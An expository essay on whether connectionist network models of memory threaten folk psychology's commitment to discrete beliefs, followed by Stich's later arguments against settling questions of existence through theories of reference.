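A network consists of simple elements called units. At any moment each unit has an activation, which is just a number. Units send signals along connections, and each connection has a weight that multiplies the signal. A positive weight tends to make the receiving unit more active, and a negative weight tends to make it less active. The receiving unit adds up these weighted signals together with a number of its own, its bias, and converts the total into an activation. A common formula is

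activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The formula turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. With inputs of 1, 0 and 1, weights of 2, −3 and 1, and a bias of −1, the total is 2 and the activation is about 0.88. If the first weight were −2, the total would be −2 and the activation about 0.12.

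Researchers feed a question into the input units as a pattern of numbers and read the answer from the output units. Hidden units, which represent neither the question nor the answer, may lie between the input and output units.

Training sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It usually starts from random weights, so the first answers are useless. In back-propagation, a program compares each output with the correct one and calculates, for every weight and bias, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should respond to. After training, everything the network has stored is in its weights and biases.

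### Henry, Alice and Inspector Clouseau

Ramsey and colleagues thought that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, have content, and cause other attitudes and behaviour. Attitudes are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one separately from the others, and if one can be active while others are inactive.

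In one example from Ramsey and colleagues, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We find nothing odd in this description. They granted that beliefs need background knowledge, since someone who knew nothing about cars, keys or refrigerators could not have this one. They claimed only that a person with that background can gain or lose the belief on its own.

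Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thought it slightly too strong to say that beliefs come and go one at a time. In her version of the example, if Henry has forgotten that he unplugged the phone, he must also have forgotten that he unplugged something. So beliefs may come and go in small clusters, but Egan accepted that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity.

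Alice's case, like that of Jay and his two reasons to stay at home, shows how one mental state can cause an action while another that could have caused it plays no part. Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office, and to talk to her research assistant, who she believes will be there. She may go for either reason or for both, and we assume that there is a fact about which. Perhaps she goes only to see her assistant, although she would have gone to send the e-mail if she had not wanted to see him.

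The same applies to reasoning. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. If he does infer it, common sense allows that he used only his belief about the train, even though he had long believed that the hotel was closed.

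Most earlier psychological models of memory could allow for such cases. In the semantic networks of Allan Collins and Ross Quillian, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others, or check whether a particular search of memory reached that node.

### Network A and Network B

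Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to show how different a connectionist memory could be. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, and therefore 68 weights and 5 biases. They wrote 16 statements about animals as strings of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. Ten of the statements were true and six were false. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. These are some of the codes:

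| Statement | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | 1 |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | 0 |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 |

Network A generalised beyond its training examples. The training included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", yet the network gave the correct answer to both. It also correctly rejected "Cats have scales", which was also missing from the training.

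In one sense, Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. The first two digits of every animal's code are 1, so the eight weights leading from those two input units contribute to every answer the network gives. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, and "Cats have fur" switches on six of the same eight. Every unit involved in the answer about dogs and fur is also involved in answers about other things. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in a given answer, although common sense assumes that we can ask this about Alice and Clouseau.

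They then trained Network B in the same way on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the node added for the new statement. But the weights of Networks A and B differed in many places, and one could not single out any of the differences as the belief that fish have eggs.

The comparison also led to a separate argument, which Fodor had suggested to them. In folk psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural kind, a group about which there are laws. Both networks store that information, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues argued that these networks share no feature that a connectionist could describe and use in a law, so they do not form a natural kind in connectionist terms.

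This second argument is weaker. Davidson and the functionalists had long accepted that the same belief might be a different physical state in different people, without concluding that beliefs do not exist. The argument about causal roles is harder to answer this way because it concerns a single believer. However, Network A illustrates that argument imperfectly, because it evaluates statements one at a time and never infers one from others. It therefore has no equivalent of Clouseau's choice between two routes to the same conclusion.

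### A conditional that works in both directions

Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works like Network A. They thought it was too early to tell, and defended only the conditional claim that if models of this sort are right, eliminativism is right too. They also restricted the claim to networks that meet three conditions:

- Storage is widely distributed, so that no one can isolate the representation of a particular proposition in the weights, biases and hidden units. This excludes networks in which one unit stands for dogs, another for fur, and a strong connection between them for the proposition that dogs have fur.
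- Representation is subsymbolic, which means that single hidden units do not work as symbols for familiar things. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described the numbers in such models as corresponding to features finer than the concepts people consciously use.
- Researchers offer the network as a model of psychological processes, and not just of the machinery that carries them out. If the brain used a network only to run a program that operates on sentences, the sentences would still be there, and some of them could be beliefs.

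Even when these conditions are met, the step to eliminativism depends on judging that such a network is too different from what folk psychology describes for the change of theory to count as conservative.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory is a network of this kind, people have no beliefs. Anyone who is certain that people have beliefs can accept this claim and conclude that human memory is not such a network. Ramsey and colleagues therefore expected Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, prominent critics of connectionism, to find the claim congenial.

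Fodor and Pylyshyn had already made a different argument against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that people who can think one thing can also think related things, and called this systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Systematicity is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols that can change places, but nothing about networks in general guarantees it. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network might describe how the brain implements a system of symbols, but not how people think. If they are right, no correct model of the mind meets the third condition, so the conditional does not threaten beliefs.

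*The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich 1994), a review of a book by Andy Clark, reports Clark's answer. Clark suggested that people's thoughts might be systematic because they learn a systematic public language, not because their brains work with symbols. He also noted that Fodor had admitted he had no account of how people draw on everything they know when deciding what to believe. Networks are good at handling many considerations at once, so Clark thought the dispute was at best a standoff.

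Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, noted that the conditional can be reversed into an argument from folk psychology against connectionism. He wanted to block the argument in both directions, and denied that common sense treats beliefs as basically discrete. On his account, a belief's identity depends moderately on other beliefs, which still leaves room for some discreteness.

The reversed argument is suspicious because it would be surprising if we could rule out a theory of how neurons store information merely by observing that someone believes there is a beer under the sofa. One explanation is that the conditional is false because belief requires less of the brain than Ramsey and colleagues supposed. Another is that a network could meet the requirement in a way they overlooked.

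### Looking for beliefs in the network

Some critics objected that networks like A and B could never be serious models of human memory. Dennett, among others, suspected that a network that could store twenty propositions would not be able to store hundreds of thousands. Researchers have since trained far larger networks, so this worry has lost its force. Critics also pointed out that Henry can remember where the keys are after simply being told, whereas a network needs extensive retraining to learn one new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they were defending only a conditional, which could still be true if such networks turned out to be bad models of people.

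The reply is logically correct, but it involves a large concession. People learn single facts easily, which is evidence that human memory differs from Network A in the very respect that matters for eliminativism. It does not follow that no network could learn this way.

A more direct objection was that the networks might store propositions separately after all, in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone who did not know the system could not find the sentence by looking at the memory, but someone who knew it could erase the sentence and leave every other one intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out such a hidden code in networks like theirs, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely. Researchers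 have since investigated this possibility in large language models.

Their own example comes closer to having such a code than they acknowledged. The first two digits are ones in the code for "eggs" and zeros in the code for every other feature, so the corresponding two input units are never active during Network A's training. Someone could therefore add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by adjusting only the eight weights that lead from these units, until the hidden units respond to it exactly as they do to "Fish have gills". The network would then give a high output for "Fish have eggs" without changing its sixteen earlier answers. The widespread differences between Networks A and B came from training a second network, and adding the proposition did not require them.

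This does not work for "Dogs have fur", which has no input units of its own. Even the change for eggs would also alter the network's response to "Dogs have eggs". But the example shows that comparing two separately trained networks does not show that adding a single proposition to one of them is impossible.

Other critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives the code for "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. One can treat these values as a point in four-dimensional space, as Churchland and Sejnowski treated patterns of neural activity, and each proposition's point could be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas a pattern of activity exists only while the network is dealing with the relevant input. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials,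 although they rarely think about it. They have held thousands of other beliefs over the same years, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested avoiding this problem by identifying the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even when there is no water nearby, Network A is always disposed to produce the pattern for "Dogs have fur" when it receives the right input. The pattern itself would be the belief in use.

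Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but denied that they are separate enough to be beliefs. If a network like theirs stored everything Clouseau believes, it would have one disposition to respond to the statement about the train and another to respond to the statement about the hotel, but both would depend on the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to make sense of the claim that only one of these dispositions played a part when the network responded to the statement that the butler is lying.

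That is a good objection if the network goes straight from the question to the answer, as Network A does, but it is less convincing for a network that passes through a series of states. By 1990 researchers such as Jeffrey Elman were building networks that feed their earlier states back in along with each new input. On its way to the conclusion about the butler, such a network might produce the pattern for "the train is out of service" but never the pattern for "the hotel is closed". It would have exercised one disposition and not the other, although both depend on the same weights. We could reasonably say that Clouseau used his belief about the train. The example doesn't show that the human brain works like this, but it gives a clear meaning to a distinction that Ramsey and colleagues thought could not apply to a distributed network.

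### Clark's counterfactual test

Clark accepted that we must be able to say which belief caused an action, but he denied that this requires a separate inner state for each belief. In *Radical Ascent* (1991), he proposed a two-step position he called dog-legged realism, after a path with a sharp bend. We first establish that someone is the kind of being that can have beliefs, which Clark thought requires a grasp of the relevant concepts and a conscious mental life. We then use counterfactuals to find out which beliefs caused an action. A belief was a cause if the person would not have acted that way without it.

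In *Do True Believers Exist?*, which appeared with Clark's paper, Stich illustrates the test with a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. The man would not have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would still have dialled if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. The test therefore correctly picks out the belief about the crash, and nobody has to find either belief in the brain.

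Stich objected that the test fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose that Clouseau inferred that the butler had lied from his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. So the inference did not depend on his having the belief about the train, even though that belief caused it. Stich added that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that could lead them to the same conclusion.

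The objection succeeds against Clark's simple counterfactual test. Philosophers of causation know the same problem from cases that don't involve minds. If one boy's stone breaks a window just before another boy's stone would have, the first stone is the cause, even though the window would have broken without it. Failing the test is therefore no evidence that a belief is not a cause. But we can tell which stone broke the window by following each one through the air, and Clark's proposal was meant to avoid the need to find anything similar in the brain.

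The test has another problem in a distributed network. To find out what Clouseau would have done without a belief, we have to imagine a network that lacks it. We could change the weights in many ways so that the network no longer accepts one statement, and these changes may have different effects on everything else. If we have no reason to prefer one of these changes, the question may have no definite answer.

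### Distributed storage and separate causes

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) challenged an assumption they attributed to Ramsey and colleagues, that when the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They presented a counterexample, which according to Egan was a very simple network with distributed storage in which one could add or delete a single representation.

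A network with only two weights shows how this is possible. It has two input units and one output unit, and the output is simply the sum of the two weighted inputs. We want it to give 3 for the input (1, 1) and 5 for the input (1, −1). The weights 4 and −1 achieve this:

- for (1, 1), the output is 4 − 1 = 3;
- for (1, −1), the output is 4 + 1 = 5.

The network uses both weights to produce each answer, so neither answer is stored separately. We can change the second answer to 7 and keep the first at 3 by changing the weights to 5 and −2, since 5 + 2 = 7 and 5 − 2 = 3. This changes one stored item without disturbing the other, even though they share both weights. The first weight rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, and for the input (1, 1) these effects cancel out. In that sense, the second item has no effect when the network answers the first question.

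The effects cancel exactly because multiplying the two inputs digit by digit and adding up the results gives zero. The example proves that distributed storage alone does not rule out functionally discrete states. It does not prove that Network A has separate beliefs, because that network's inputs overlap much more and its hidden units complicate matters further. One has to examine a particular network to find out whether it has such states.

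Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that no feature of their network was really both causally discrete and distributed. The same objection could be made about the eight weights that would add "Fish have eggs" to Network A. It is harder to make about the network with two weights, because each weight helps store both items. Ramsey was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel about the argument from natural kinds, and he offered a revised version of that argument.

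Forster and Saidel thought folk psychology and connectionism were best seen as complementary theories, each with its own limitations, which would develop together where they overlap. Their view resembles Patricia Churchland's picture of psychology and neuroscience evolving together, but they did not share her expectation that little of folk psychology would survive.

### Whether common sense has a view of the brain

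Egan objected that Ramsey and colleagues had moved too quickly from claiming that no separate part of a network represents a proposition to claiming that the representation of that proposition causes nothing. The second claim follows only if a representation must be a separate part of the network to be a cause. Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for that condition, and researchers who worked on distributed representations did not regard such representations as causally idle.

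Egan added that even if connectionists had no use for these representations in their laws, beliefs could still be causes. A state that matters in one science may correspond to something complicated and arbitrary in a more basic science. Her example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that it causes the disease, and they would not be wrong just because its structure has no special significance in biochemistry. The example was not ideal, since biochemists had traced the disease to a small change in haemoglobin in the 1950s, but the general point does not depend on it. Similarly, a belief may be discrete in folk psychology without being a discrete item in a theory of networks.

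This is right, but it does not fully answer the question about Alice. If she went to the office only to see her assistant, something must distinguish her from someone who went only to send e-mail. The difference need not be a separate part of her brain. But if the two women were alike in every way that could affect their decisions, it is hard to see why one explanation would be true of Alice and the other false. Egan did suggest where to look for the difference. She thought a network's history and weights might explain its lasting beliefs, while its current pattern of activity might explain the beliefs active on a given occasion. She saw no reason to insist, as Ramsey and colleagues seemed to, that one kind of state must explain both.

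Egan called her position minimalism. It holds that folk psychology is committed to inner states that have content and cause behaviour, but not to any account of how the brain realises them. She therefore disagreed with philosophers who treat beliefs as mere patterns in behaviour. Psychologists find that people explain one another's actions by treating beliefs, desires and character traits as causes, but Egan knew of no evidence that people share any view about the underlying mechanisms. Children are competent folk psychologists by the age of six or seven, and there is no sign that by then they have come to believe that mental causes must be separate structures.

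Folk psychology could still be refuted if minimalism is true. If Martian scientists operated a robot's limbs and speech by remote control, the robot might behave just like a person, but its own beliefs and desires would not be causing its behaviour. If most apparent people were robots of this kind, much of folk psychology would be false. Egan thought that only a scenario as fantastic as this would clearly show that.

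Egan applied the same reasoning to Martin Davies's argument about concepts. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. Davies held that on our ordinary view both inferences come from mastery of one concept, so a single inner mechanism must produce both. Distributed networks often have no such mechanism. In Smolensky's example, the pattern of activity for coffee in a cup has only a family resemblance to the pattern for coffee in a jar. If brains work like this, Davies argued, we are not thinkers in the ordinary sense. Egan agreed that both inferences show mastery of the concept of a bachelor, but she denied that our ordinary view includes any claim about whether this mastery involves one mechanism or several. She suspected that philosophers had picked up the idea of a single mechanism from twenty years of computational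 theories of mind.

Clark reached a similar view about concepts, and by 1994 he had gone further than Egan about beliefs, rejecting the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs and desires as straightforward causes. He kept the condition that a thinker must be conscious, and added that anyone who grasps a concept must be able to judge that they have misapplied it in the past. These conditions were meant to exclude beings such as the remotely controlled robot. Stich was fairly sure that his cat could not make such a judgment, and said that many members of his family would vigorously deny that the cat therefore had no beliefs.

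In *Propositional modularity*, by contrast, Frankish (2004) agreed with Ramsey and colleagues that folk psychology is committed to separately stored beliefs. He thought such beliefs could exist at the level of what he called the supermind, where people form beliefs actively and with the help of language, so the basic processes of the brain need not contain them.

These philosophers all knew the ordinary concept of belief well but disagreed about what it implies. Stich concluded in his review of Clark that nobody could settle the matter by reflection, and admitted that he was as guilty as anyone of trying. Psychologists' experiments had revealed surprising things about people's intuitive ideas of motion that no one had found by introspection, and he expected the same of their ideas about the mind. But by then he was no longer convinced that whether beliefs exist depends on what ordinary people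 think about them.

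## 1988–1998: Stich withdraws the step from a false theory to no beliefs

In the 1980s, eliminativists and their critics mostly argued about whether folk psychology is false. William Lycan pointed out in *Judgement and Justification* (1988) that even if it is, eliminativism does not follow. We might have beliefs but misdescribe them, as ancient stargazers misdescribed the stars. To rule this out, eliminativists need a further assumption about what a word like "belief" refers to when the theory behind it is wrong.

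Lycan, as quoted in Bishop and Stich's *The Flight to Reference* (1998), assumed instead that the word *belief* "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He was willing to give up "fairly large chunks" of folk psychology without concluding that we are no longer talking about belief. He expected psychologists to discover that beliefs are information-bearing inner states of some kind, perhaps with only a few of the properties that common sense gives them.

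Stich later wrote that Lycan had woken him from his "dogmatic slumbers" (Cohnitz 2007, *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*). Over the next ten years, Stich gave up his argument that beliefs do not exist and also came to reject Lycan's argument that they do.

### Two accounts of what words refer to

Eliminativists rarely explained why the falsity of a theory would show that the things it posits do not exist, but many seem to have relied on a description theory of reference. On this theory, a term refers to whatever fits, or nearly fits, the descriptions its users associate with it.

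David Lewis had worked out a version for theoretical terms in 1970 and 1972. He compared a theory to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to commit the murder, that X had once been the victim's business partner, and so on. Nobody needs a separate definition of "X", because X is whoever fits the detective's description of X. If no three people did anything like this, the letters name nobody.

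To treat folk psychology in the same way, one replaces its special terms with variables. A tiny part of the result might read: "There are states x and y such that seeing rain usually causes x, disliking the last soaking usually causes y, and x and y together usually cause people to take an umbrella." "The belief that it is raining" refers to whatever state plays the part of x. For Lewis, the term refers to a state even if it only comes close to playing the part, but refers to nothing if no state comes close.

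Lycan leaned instead towards the causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had developed in the 1970s. On this theory, a term refers to whatever its use traces back to through the right causal chain, even if users are badly wrong about that thing. The chain begins when someone introduces the word for a thing or a kind of thing, often by pointing at an example. Others pick up the word, intending to use it for the same thing, and pass it on.

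Stich contrasted the two theories with the example of Jonah. Suppose the biblical story grew by exaggeration from the duller adventures of a real man, and that someone else, unknown to the storytellers, really did survive for three days inside a great fish. On the description theory "Jonah" refers to the man in the fish, and on the causal-historical theory it refers to the man whose adventures were exaggerated. Most philosophers find the second answer obviously right. Putnam gave a similar account of words for kinds, such as "water" and "tiger". People referred to water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H₂O, because they had introduced the word for the stuff in their lakes and rivers.

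### Planets, phlogiston and beliefs

The choice between these theories can reverse the verdict on whether a term refers to anything. Suppose that a strict description theorist requires nearly all of the associated descriptions to be true, while a liberal causal theorist accepts almost any amount of error. They would judge three terms as follows:

| Term | Strict description theory | Liberal causal theory | What people now say |
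|---|---|---|---|
| "Planet", as ancient astronomers used it | Refers to nothing | Refers to Venus, Mars and others | Planets exist |
| "Phlogiston" | Refers to nothing | Arguably refers to oxygen | Phlogiston does not exist |
| "Belief", if folk psychology is badly wrong | Refers to nothing | Refers to an inner state we have misdescribed | Disputed |

Nothing fits the ancient astronomers' description of the planets, because there are no crystal spheres to carry them. But the astronomers introduced the word for certain lights that wander among the stars, and most of those lights were what we now call planets. A causal theorist can therefore say that the astronomers were talking about planets, but still has to account for the sun and the moon, which the ancients also counted as planets.

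Chemists used the word "phlogiston" because of what they saw when things burned, and oxygen plays a central part in burning. It seems a liberal causal theorist could say that "phlogiston" had always referred to oxygen. On this view, the chemists were merely wrong to think that oxygen left the burning material rather than combining with it.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon used this example against Lycan in a footnote to their 1990 paper on neural networks. If a word still refers however wrong the theory that uses it is, they argued, it is hard to see how anyone could ever show that a theory's posits do not exist. They were equally unhappy with strict description theories, on which a few mistakes in a theory are enough to eliminate its posits. Stich later noted that this view leads to "pan-eliminativism". Nearly every theory we now accept probably contains some mistakes, so hardly anything we believe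 in would exist.

The complaint about phlogiston is not quite fair to causal theorists, who do not think that every causal connection fixes what a word refers to. Chemists introduced "phlogiston" as the name of whatever burning things give off, not by pointing to a sample, and a causal theorist can say that this attempt to name something failed. But then descriptions help determine what a word refers to. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, combined the causal and description theories in this way in 1993, using the example of the chemist Joseph Priestley, who produced oxygen but called it "dephlogisticated air". As Bishop and Stich explain Kitcher's theory, the term referred to nothing when Priestley meant air without the substance that burning things emit, but it referred to oxygen when he meant the gas that he and his mice had just been breathing.

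The simple theories each get an easy case wrong. The strict description theory would imply that the planets don't exist, and the liberal causal theory may imply that phlogiston exists. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that the correct theory must lie in between. An intermediate theory has to specify how wrong, and in what ways, people can be about a thing while their word still refers to it. Eliminativists and their critics disagree about this for "belief", so they would also disagree about which intermediate theory to accept.

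### A question that may have no answer

In 1991, in his reply to Andy Clark, Stich withdrew the footnote. He had noticed a weakness in the argument for eliminativism, and it seemed more serious the more he tried to fix it. He still assumed that whether beliefs exist depends on which theory of reference is correct. But he now thought that no theory of reference is correct for words in seriously mistaken theories, so questions about what those words refer to generally have no definite answer.

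Stich reached this conclusion by asking what would make a theory of reference right. Philosophers test such theories against intuitions about cases like Jonah's. Stich thought this method made sense if people have a tacit theory of reference that guides their intuitions, much as tacit knowledge of grammar guides their judgements about sentences. A philosopher's theory of reference is then descriptive psychology, and is right if it matches the tacit theory.

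A tacit theory need not cover every case, however. People rely on it in ordinary situations, and as Stich put it, "Where nature doesn't itch, folk theory often doesn't scratch." In a test he proposed, you take a theory you accept and one of its central terms, such as "gene", and imagine that scientists replace the theory's claims one by one with incompatible ones. After each replacement, you ask whether "gene", as used in the old theory, referred to anything. In Stich's experience, once people imagined the theory was seriously mistaken, they often had no clear intuition either way.

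If our tacit theory does not settle such cases, the odd consequence is that eliminativism could never be true. If folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists think, there is no answer to whether "believes that p" refers to anything, so eliminativism is neither true nor false. If folk psychology is roughly right, eliminativism is false.

Stich admitted that he needed more data. According to Cohnitz, Stich later described a pilot survey in which he told people what Democritus had said about atoms, or Gregor Mendel about genes, and what modern scientists say. He then asked whether the earlier thinker had been referring to the same things as modern scientists. He abandoned the project after about a hundred responses because people rarely agreed and he could find no principle behind their answers.

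The survey gives Stich only weak support, since people who disagree may each have a definite view. Phlogiston, caloric and demons also seem to count against him, because they all belonged to seriously mistaken theories, yet hardly anyone hesitates to say that they do not exist. Stich could answer that people are sure there is no phlogiston without having a clear view about what the word referred to. But then people can decide what exists without first deciding what words refer to. Stich had not yet drawn this conclusion in 1991, but he soon did.

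### Other ways to connect words with things

Stich had a second argument, which he had developed at greater length in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He thought that even if our tacit theory of reference did give a definite answer, and the answer was that "believes that p" refers to nothing, this result would be "profoundly uninteresting".

Stich was inclined to think that a causal-historical theory best describes our intuitions about reference, but the causal chains it has to include differ greatly. The chain linking his use of "Rebecca" to his daughter is unlike the chain linking his use of "water" to water, and both are unlike the one linking "quark" to quarks. He could find nothing these chains have in common except that our intuitions count them all as ways of referring.

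Many other collections of chains would connect at least some words to different things, and Stich called the resulting relations REFERENCE*, REFERENCE** and so on. Even if "believes that p" does not refer to anyone, it may REFER* to many people. If reference differs from REFERENCE* only in happening to match our intuitions, Stich could not see why anyone should care which of the two relations "believes that p" has to people.

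The obvious answer is that we care about beliefs, not about the word "belief". Someone who asks whether there is any milk in the fridge does not care whether "milk" REFERS* to the orange juice. Stich would have said that this misses his point, because he thought that whether beliefs exist depended on whether the word refers. But the example suggests that it is a mistake to make the first question depend on the second.

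### Folk semantics and proto-science

Stich next questioned the purpose of theories of reference. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992), he had complained that philosophers were proposing theories of how thoughts get their content without saying what such a theory was supposed to do. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he raised the same problem about words and distinguished two projects that a theorist of reference might have in mind, which he called folk semantics and proto-science.

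A theorist who pursues folk semantics tries to describe the tacit theory behind our intuitions about reference, as Stich had assumed in 1991. In his *Replies to Critics*, Stich explains that such a description leaves open whether the tacit theory is true. The theory might be like folk physics, our everyday understanding of how objects move. In experiments around 1980, Michael McCloskey and his colleagues found that many people expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube, as if the tube had given it a tendency to curve. Physicists can show that they are wrong. If our tacit theory of reference is similar, our intuitions about "belief" could also be wrong, and describing them would not tell us whether the word refers.

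Alternatively, folk semantics might be like grammar. Many linguists hold that a sentence is grammatical in a dialect if the tacit grammar of its speakers counts it as grammatical. A linguist can misdescribe that grammar, but the speakers' grammar cannot itself be wrong about which sentences are grammatical. If reference works the same way, "belief" refers to whatever our tacit theory implies that it refers to. (Experimenters, Stich among them, reported from 2004 onwards that intuitions about reference may vary between cultures.)

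A theorist who pursues proto-science ignores our intuitions and looks for a relation between words and things that some science needs for its explanations. In 1996 Stich considered linguistics, cognitive psychology, anthropology, evolutionary biology and the history of science, and doubted that any of them made real explanatory use of such a relation. He suspected that if they did, they would use different ones. For example, a historian explaining why Priestley's experiments worked may connect "dephlogisticated air" with oxygen, while a psychologist explaining what Priestley expected may be more interested in the descriptions he had in mind. If the sciences used several relations, an eliminativist would need a reason to rely on one rather than another.

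### Black holes and Venus

None of these arguments depends on anything special about beliefs. Cohnitz reports that John Searle and Christopher Gauker convinced Stich of this with the example of black holes. If beliefs exist only if "belief" refers to something, then presumably black holes exist only if "black hole" refers to something. Stich's reasoning would then imply that the question of whether black holes exist either has no answer or is not worth asking, no matter how good the astronomers' evidence is.

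Frank Jackson pressed the same point on Stich. As Stich recalls, Jackson argued that if the reasoning works for beliefs, it also works for the big bang, Venus and cures for AIDS. Nobody should accept that a cure for AIDS would be uninteresting just because people could have used the word "cure" differently.

Replacing folk semantics with proto-science would not help either. Astronomers would then have to wait for linguists or psychologists to agree on a theory of reference before they could say whether there are black holes. If the two groups settled on different theories, astronomers might get two answers. So Stich decided that the mistake lay in a step that he, Lycan and many others had taken for granted, rather than in their choice of an account of reference.

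That step is an example of semantic ascent, which means settling whether Fs exist by asking whether the word "F" refers to anything. In *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich argued against combining semantic ascent with a theory of reference to decide what exists. By 1996 he no longer thought that the question of whether beliefs exist depended on which account of reference was correct. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises the book as claiming that there is no single correct account of reference, and therefore no correct answer about eliminativism, but that was Stich's position in 1991.

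### Bishop and Stich's argument

Stich admitted that readers had found his argument in the book long, complicated and rather obscure. Two years later, he and Michael Bishop published a shorter argument against a strategy they called "the flight to reference". Philosophers who use it adopt a theory of reference, apply it to a word, and then draw a conclusion about something other than words, such as whether beliefs exist.

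Let R be any relation between words and things that a philosopher proposes as reference. It might be the relation between a word and whatever fits most of the associated descriptions, or the relation between a word and whatever lies at the start of the right causal chain. To get from words to things, the philosopher needs every instance of this schema:

For every x, x is F if and only if "F" stands in the relation R to x.

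If "F" is "pig", the schema is that something is a pig if and only if "pig" stands in R to it. This is obvious only if R really is reference, and many relations between words and things do not satisfy the schema. For example, let R be the relation between a word and whatever most of its users would apply it to. When most people thought whales were fish, "fish" stood in this relation to whales, but whales were not fish.

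The eliminativist's argument, with the schema made explicit, goes as follows:

1. Folk psychology is a radically false theory, and "belief" is one of its central terms.
2. A theoretical term stands in the description relation only to things that have most of the properties specified by its theory. Therefore "belief" stands in this relation to nothing.
3. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" stands in the description relation to it.
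4. Therefore there are no beliefs.

Lycan could grant the first line and argue for the opposite conclusion:

1. Folk psychology is a radically false theory, and "belief" is one of its central terms.
2. "Belief" stands in the causal-historical relation to a certain kind of inner state. Let s be a state of this kind.
3. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" stands in the causal-historical relation to it.
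4. Therefore s is a belief, and beliefs exist.

The two versions of line 3 cannot both be true if "belief" stands in one relation to s and not in the other, because one version would then imply that s is a belief and the other that it is not. So at most one of the two relations satisfies the schema, and perhaps neither does. Bishop and Stich pointed out that neither eliminativists nor Lycan had argued for their version of line 3, and said that as far as they knew, nobody had ever tried to.

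Bishop and Stich were happy to grant that the schema is true by definition, so that nothing counts as reference unless it satisfies the schema. But then a philosopher who claims that R is reference has to show that R satisfies it. A philosopher who denies that reference must satisfy the schema can call R "reference" without showing this, but cannot use the schema in line 3 without some other argument for it.

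Some philosophers, including Hartry Field and Paul Horwich, hold a deflationary view, on which there is nothing more to reference than the schema. They say that "pig" refers to pigs, "belief" refers to beliefs if there are any, and no deeper relation explains these facts. They can accept the schema without further argument, but they can't use it to find out whether beliefs exist, because they would have to show that an inner state is a belief before they could show that "belief" refers to it.

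### Neptune and the track record of a theory

Philip Kitcher had relied on a similar step from reference to truth when he argued that scientists who held discarded theories had still discovered many truths. In his view, Priestley was referring to oxygen when he said that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air, and so said something true. Bishop and Stich objected that Kitcher needed to show that the complicated relation he called reference was connected with truth in this way.

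Kitcher suggested in reply that scientists reason like this all the time. In the 1840s, astronomers could not explain the orbit of Uranus. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each inferred that another planet existed, and then worked out roughly where it was and how bright it would look. On 23 September 1846, the day he received Le Verrier's letter, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune, which looked like an eighth-magnitude star missing from his charts. Kitcher thought one could similarly infer from how Priestley used a term that it referred to oxygen, and infer from this that what Priestley said was true.

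Bishop and Stich agreed that the astronomers had reasoned well, but said they could do so because Newton's physics was extremely well confirmed. The astronomers could use it to calculate Neptune's brightness instead of stipulating it. Philosophers of reference had no theory with comparable support.

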